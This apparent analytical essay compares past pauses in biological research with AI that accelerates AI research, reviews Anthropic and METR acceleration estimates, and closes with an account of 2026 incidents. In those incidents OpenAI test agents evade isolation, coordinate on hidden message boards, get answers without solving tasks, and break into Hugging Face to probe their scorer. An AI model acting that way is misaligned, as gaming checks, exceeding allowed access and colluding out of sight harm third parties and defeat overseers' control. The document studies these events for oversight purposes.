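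A list of viruses is easy to apply but leaves out anything new. Listing outcomes instead covers new organisms, but people then argue about probabilities. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain suspended until the new system is running, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American microbiologists' society argues for funding safer facilities and training instead.

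The policy also has two large gaps. It can't stop privately funded work, because that would take an act of Congress, and it exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents.

An earlier American case suggests that when a government withdraws only its own money, research can continue privately. From 1980 the United States had no board that could approve research on in vitro fertilisation, which in effect banned federal funding. Private clinics carried on, and Cook-Deegan concludes that the government lost the ability to control the research or even to monitor it as a result. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so governments that wanted to limit it would need laws, or control over something the companies need, such as chips.

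### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos pass to later generations. Countries chose different ways to forbid such changes long before anyone could make them reliably. Germany made them a crime, Britain's licensing authority was not allowed to permit them, and an American committee said only that it would not "at present" consider proposals. Cook-Deegan liked the American wording because a strict ban can block things its drafters never imagined. German law, for example, would have blocked a treatment to let women with faulty mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, have healthy children who were genetically their own.

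CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing DNA, made the question urgent. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue. Their statement set no end date and asked for regular reviews. The Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) pointed out that the academies had no regulatory power.

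This restraint held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The editing was imprecise, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the American academies as support, although it would have allowed trials only under strict conditions that he didn't meet. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but hadn't alerted the authorities.

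Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2023, a third international summit still called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. But later that year an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing and would work on safety first.

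One person with a small team was able to break this restraint because CRISPR is cheap and thousands of clinics can implant embryos. Yet those three children are the only edited children whose births have been confirmed. The breach harmed particular children and damaged trust, but it didn't make further breaches unavoidable, and the reaction to it probably strengthened the norm. A stronger norm wouldn't help if the first breach were irreversible for everyone, as it may be under the incremental argument's fifth premise.

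### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror-image drug can last longer in the body because enzymes don't recognise it. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might not recognise it either, so it could infect people, animals and plants while spreading through the environment.

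In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows they would be safe. According to a summary in slides from the National Academies, they wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue and suggested discussing rules for technologies between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria.

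The warning against creating mirror life came early. Some scientists thought it was more than ten years away and would need large investments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. Nobody has announced plans to defy the warning. Scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025), and an international working group is preparing policy recommendations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General have said that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror organisms.

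Even so, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the wide agreement suggests. The difficulty lies in the steps leading up to a mirror cell, such as making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. A Chinese laboratory led by Ting Zhu made mirror versions of the ribosome's RNA in 2022. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before, at or after the ribosome.

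Research towards mirror life fits the incremental argument, since each step has a respectable use and the danger comes only at the end. In this case, though, people can describe the dangerous end point exactly, and a chemist can list what is still missing. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to begin work on laws and treaties now, because these take so long, and not to rely on defences against mirror bacteria.

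### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. It permits research for medicine and defence, so whether a fermentation tank is legal depends on what its owners intend to use it for.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records, was building the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time the treaty took effect. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and operated partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only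 after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but their government's secret weapons programme set out to make bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill, the first kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to defer. For years, nobody outside the country could prove it. Compliance with the 1974 pause was therefore "universal" only among laboratories that published their work.

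The treaty still did some good by making biological weapons shameful. No government now openly claims to have them, and most countries appear never to have tried to build them. But they also had little reason to, because germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the side using them. Grace adds that genetic engineering doesn't seem to have made biological warfare much more dangerous in practice, and quotes David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar, as saying that natural organisms remained the more promising weapons. A comparable ban on AI would require governments to give up something far more useful to them.

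### Technologies that people could have built and didn't

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harm to others. Berg's decision in 1972 arguably doesn't meet this strict definition, since he was partly protecting himself and his staff. Mirror life barely qualifies, because the organism itself would bring its makers little profit.

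*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that states and companies have delayed or abandoned surprisingly many strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

Critics ask how many of these cases involve restraint at all. Early electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol because of masculine ideas about motoring, but they also had poor batteries. If a technology failed because it was expensive or didn't work, we can't learn from it whether people can resist one that does work. Maas recognises the problem. *No True Scotland*, a later essay, warns against choosing historical evidence so that a theory can't be refuted, but also criticises people for dismissing inconvenient cases too quickly.

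Restrictions on experiments can hold back valuable medical research for decades. From 1979 to 2006, the United States barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, after an earlier vaccine seemed to have caused rheumatic fever in children. The bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. The fact that a restriction lasted a long time therefore doesn't show that it was wise.

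Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, sets out evidence on both sides of whether somebody else will invent what one group gives up. Inventors explore a vast range of possibilities haphazardly, and a technology that gets an early lead tends to keep it, so a neglected path can stay neglected. But if only a few designs are useful, people will probably find them by many routes. AI that improves AI looks more like the second case, because better coding tools, training methods and automated testing all lead towards it.

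The famous cases and the longer lists are both biased samples. Berg's pause is well known because eminent scientists announced it in a leading journal and invited reporters to the conference. Researchers who quietly drop an idea or break a rule leave few records. Until Pasechnik defected, a historian could easily have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. The lists also don't count the times people wanted to stop and failed, so even 160 good cases of restraint wouldn't show how often restraint works.

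### What went with success, and how AI compares

The cases suggest five conditions that make restraint easier. Almost any set of conditions could be made to fit so few cases, so these five are better used as questions about AI than as general laws.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | More transmissible viruses | Heritable editing | Mirror life | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only at the frontier |
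| Recognisable technique | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes, except for early steps | No |
| Little immediate profit | Yes, until about 1976 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Plausible accident | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the child | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted containment | Yes, after Asilomar | Disputed | No | No | No |

Of the conditions that make it easier to hold back research, AI best meets the need for a small number of laboratories. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the people who would have to agree could meet in one room, as the biologists did at Asilomar. This advantage may not last, since rivals catch up quickly and researchers can test many ideas on small models.

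Research on AI that improves AI is much harder to recognise than the restricted biology experiments were. A biologist knows when she is putting a virus gene into a bacterium, but AI that improves AI uses the same coding tools as ordinary software work. Any rule would have to define the restricted work by its purpose, scale or results, and judging by the disputes over virus research, definitions based on results lead to years of argument.

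Profit is the largest difference between the biology and AI cases. The Asilomar statement noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, and the 1977 breach came soon after it gained one. AI companies already earn money from the coding tools that speed up their own research. A pause would immediately cost them income, whereas most of the biologists of 1974 risked losing only time and credit.

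There have now been real accidents with AI, including the agents that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. But AI researchers don't face the same personal risk as biologists. A dangerous microbe first threatens the researcher handling it, which is partly why Berg stopped. An AI researcher is at no greater risk than anyone else from a system that escapes control, and may gain far more from building it.

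Containment affects how a pause ends more than whether it starts. Scientists have held back from mirror life partly because they don't trust any containment, and they are willing to wait because they would lose little by it. The biologists of 1975 wanted the benefits of their technique, and they could resume work because they had weakened bacteria to use. AI also offers large benefits, but it has no trusted equivalent of those bacteria. The nearest equivalent is that a frontier model needs many specialised chips, which limits where it can run, but any data centre with enough of those chips could run it.

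In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prevent harm from AI. She found the risks about equally speculative, but those from AI more novel. She also thought that efforts to address the risks of recombinant DNA had stronger support from leading scientists in the field, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. This difference has narrowed now that OpenAI's chief scientist has asked laboratories to slow down. But the people who asked for the 1974 pause also stopped their own experiments, and their letter specified which ones.

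## Measurements inside AI companies: how much of the research AI now does

Fermi knew how close his pile was to the threshold because he took a new reading every night. The nearest equivalent for AI is AI companies' internal data on how much of their research AI does, how well it does it, and whether models are improving faster than before. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published some in its June 2026 essay and showed others to METR.

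### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably slightly too low, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and other automated tools produced some of the remaining lines.

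A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Engineers who dictated every line to an AI would reach 100% and save only some typing. Output per person is more informative. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

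Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. In the simplest economic model:

research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research per person. This estimate depends little on how well coding can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less time coding and more on the work that limits their progress, so they could produce eight times the code only if each hour of coding had become far more productive. If it substitutes well, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough.

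| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early 2025 experiment, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, the gain per researcher falls to about 2 times. AI also makes it easy to write code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa's colleagues, for instance, built a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times but notes that others at METR disagree.

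Research needs compute as well as labour, so a company whose researchers each get 2.5 times as much done progresses less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the company's overall speed-up equals the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55. By this formula, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher makes the company progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take a 3.5-fold gain.

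### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times.

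Part of the disagreement comes from how people interpret the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both estimates can be true, because someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time, but might not have bothered to build it otherwise.

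Even the lower answers may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so we can't infer from that experiment how wrong people are now. But METR also examined seven survey respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know this research best, reported smaller gains than any other group.

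Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. A better method would be to pick some tasks at random for people to do without AI, as METR did in 2025. Kwa reports that this has become impractical because developers no longer want to work without AI.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

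The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all start from the same code. It shows very rapid improvement at one kind of research work, where someone has already set the goal and a computer can score every attempt.

Anthropic also tried a more open-ended project, on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

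The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the comparison favors them. But at about $22 an hour in compute, they cost less than a researcher's salary. The more serious weakness is that their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. A search that tries many ideas against one score can find methods that work better on the test than on the original problem.

How well a model chooses what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It then showed several models the session up to that point, asked each what it would do next, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge could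 see how the session ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had done badly, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models have better judgement than people. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview did about that well, it would beat the researcher half the time overall only if the researcher did badly on roughly two thirds of research decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving, because both models faced the same moments.

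Anthropic replies that brilliant judgement matters less than people assume, because most progress comes in small steps of the kind Claude handles best. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, the company argues, each person could direct much more work than before. This seems right but incomplete. The company also says that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When experiments take little effort and ideas are plentiful, choosing the right ones becomes a larger part of the job, and by the company's own evidence people are still better at that than Claude.

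Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. A company in that position gains from appearing to have unusually powerful tools. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. Along with the 64% figure, Anthropic did publish the unflattering 20%, though in a footnote.

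### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could manage tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could manage tasks that take around three hours.

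Anthropic says the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Its examples are Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. These examples don't show the acceleration, because the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, so the claim depends on the longer series of models that METR has tested.

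A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, but an agent's time horizon must be shorter at 80% than at 50%, and neither figure measures whether the agent notices its own failures.

The tasks used for this measure are becoming too short. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Someone could write longer tasks, but calibrating a month-long task takes a skilled person a month. Measurement therefore gets slower and more expensive while the models improve faster.

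Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. Progress sped up around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers also began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The measure that didn't accelerate was built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't trained their models for those conditions, so progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of work they were training for. A new training method can also cause a burst of progress even if AI did none of the research.

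### METR's assessment of the overall pace

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate whether AI was speeding up the company as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, until 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen staff and examined data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's AI, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

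METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

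When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look larger than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. Overall, METR judged that the pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. Most of the team agreed, but not all.

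The public can't reproduce the full pattern from released models alone, so people who follow only product launches see the acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models are also consistent with Mythos being a single large jump in an otherwise steady rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's more recent internal models made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

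A faster pace of progress could have causes other than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with an unusually large amount of compute. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to its normal trend. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which had access to the compute data, was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration.

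METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, that would mean AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. If it rose only to 1.4, AI added about 0.3. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now run far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

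METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where the redactions mattered, but it couldn't show what they covered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check.

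Mowshowitz thinks the published figures are the weaker part of METR's case and the redacted evidence is stronger. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it. The assessment is better evidence than a company's own announcement, because people with no stake in Anthropic's share price chose the methods and reached the conclusions. But METR says readers still have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should.

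### How a company passes a threshold by degrees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

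This looks like a sharp line, but in 2026 nobody could point to the day Anthropic crossed it, or agree on whether it had.

| Month in 2026 | Statement or estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: "well short of" a sustained doubling | Kwa |
| August | Anthropic in public: significantly faster, not yet twice as fast | Brinsa |
| August | Anthropic in private: just under 2, plausibly more | Brinsa |
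| September | Anthropic: at least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| November | METR: about 2 | Brinsa |
| November | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" the threshold | Cotra |

The two August statements come from the public and private versions of the same risk report. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic expressed less confidence than before even in the public version, because its most concrete tests no longer showed further improvement. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers told that the pace had "not yet" doubled would be unlikely to guess that the company had a figure 1.5% short of doubling, with an uncertainty many times larger than that gap. METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have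 been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks the November assessment shows that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

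Some delay is unavoidable when people measure a gradual change imprecisely. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily to three times its old level over two years, and estimates of it could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3. The true pace doubles after one year, but from about the sixth month to the nineteenth, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it has doubled. During that year or so, a company could honestly say that it hasn't clearly crossed the line, even though critics would be right that it may have.

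The measured speed-up depends on the baseline. Anthropic's rule compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's comparison period runs until October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably during 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the real speed-up is larger than 1.9. The real speed-up is smaller if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the comparison period, as METR thinks possible, because the baseline would then be too slow.

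The rule favors early warning because it depends only on what Anthropic "expects" and whether AI is "plausibly" the cause. A company that waits for proof of both applies a stricter test than its own rule requires. This supports the incremental argument's claim that people can cross a line without knowing it, although doubling the pace of research is a warning sign, not itself a loss of control.

In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, in which case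 a warning triggered only by full automation would come after most of the acceleration.

### Forecasts from these data

Expectations have changed quickly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) projected that if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Nine months later, Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gave a better than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark, who later co-wrote Anthropic's essay, relied on public information and called the conclusion reluctant.

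METR's assessment moved the dates even earlier. Cotra estimated that doubling Anthropic's pace would initially take a four- to nine-fold speed-up in labour. The easiest improvements are made first, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new rate, and Cotra thinks the speed-up must now be about ten-fold. Cotra notes that this fits informal Slack polls in which staff reported, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

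On 10 November the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts too, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

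These forecasts don't independently confirm one another, because they rely on data from the same company and several use the same assessment. They also depend heavily on the starting figure. If the whole acceleration came from faster researchers, Greenblatt's formula would convert METR's figure of 1.9 into a gain of about 3.2 times per researcher, and its figure of 1.4 into a gain of about 1.8 times. Both are far below Cotra's figure of ten, which allows for growth in training compute and for improvements getting harder to find. METR treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

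Technical workers expected slower gains. The median respondent in METR's spring survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The rise was about 54% in the first year, with 25% expected in the second. The respondents may have been too cautious, as some specialists were. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

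Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether compute runs short, and the economists' models leave both uncertain. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good reasons to rule bottlenecks out or only found no evidence of them. A year of doubled progress is a good reason to expect another fast year, but it is weak evidence about later years.

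### Vague tasks, judgement and dependence

Benchmarks need clear questions and gradable answers, so METR limits its headline conclusion to well-specified tasks. A model that gets twice as good at such tasks may improve much less at deciding whether a surprising result is real, or at noticing that a team has spent a month on the wrong question.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judges success, chiefly by whether Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a session can still count as a success if the user misses a mistake. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month as people learn what to hand over.

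The figures are even less informative about dependence, the other route to losing control. They measure how much AI adds, but none measures how well staff could still do the work without it. One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of change productivity figures would miss, since output can keep rising while people's understanding of the work declines.

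One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring oversight. The company looked at the bugs behind past incidents on its public website and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer clearly helps, but it would still have missed the rest. Human review is already a bottleneck, so the company will be tempted to let the automated reviewer do more of it.

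## Incidents and experiments: does control weaken as systems improve?

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than productivity figures of whether people can still see and stop what AI does. In these incidents, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) did things their developers had tried to prevent. If control weakens in small steps, we should find that people missed or accepted earlier signs of these incidents.

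### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but over three days hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of the damage.

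In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and another needed a missing protein database. Agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
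| 12–13 May | Left notes that grew into a message board | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service | Investigated an alert, but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, made repairs and restarted tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Didn't notice |
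| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and stopped the tests |

Staff therefore saw warning signs three times before the break-in. The responders in June found the message board, but when the company repaired the service in July, the leaders of incident response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July.

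METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the trouble started with impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

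Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Hundreds of them then attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, in case it checked how they had got the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never included such a check.

METR spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. METR did not investigate the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave its own agents. Outsiders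 therefore can't tell which limits those agents knew about.

### How training rewarded the behaviour

When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating had become more common over time. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program obtained the program itself and copied it. The agent earned a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased for the same reason. Nobody at OpenAI chose this outcome. Each reward changed the model only slightly, and this is the clearest example in these incidents of small steps adding up.

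The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Counting incidents would not have revealed that increase. Agents were also more likely to join the message board if OpenAI gave them longer to reason. OpenAI wanted its agents to be persistent, but their persistence made the unwanted behaviour worse.

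### Claude models in real systems

A trend within one model's training doesn't show that each new model is harder to control than the last. Anthropic's incidents are more useful here because they involved several models.

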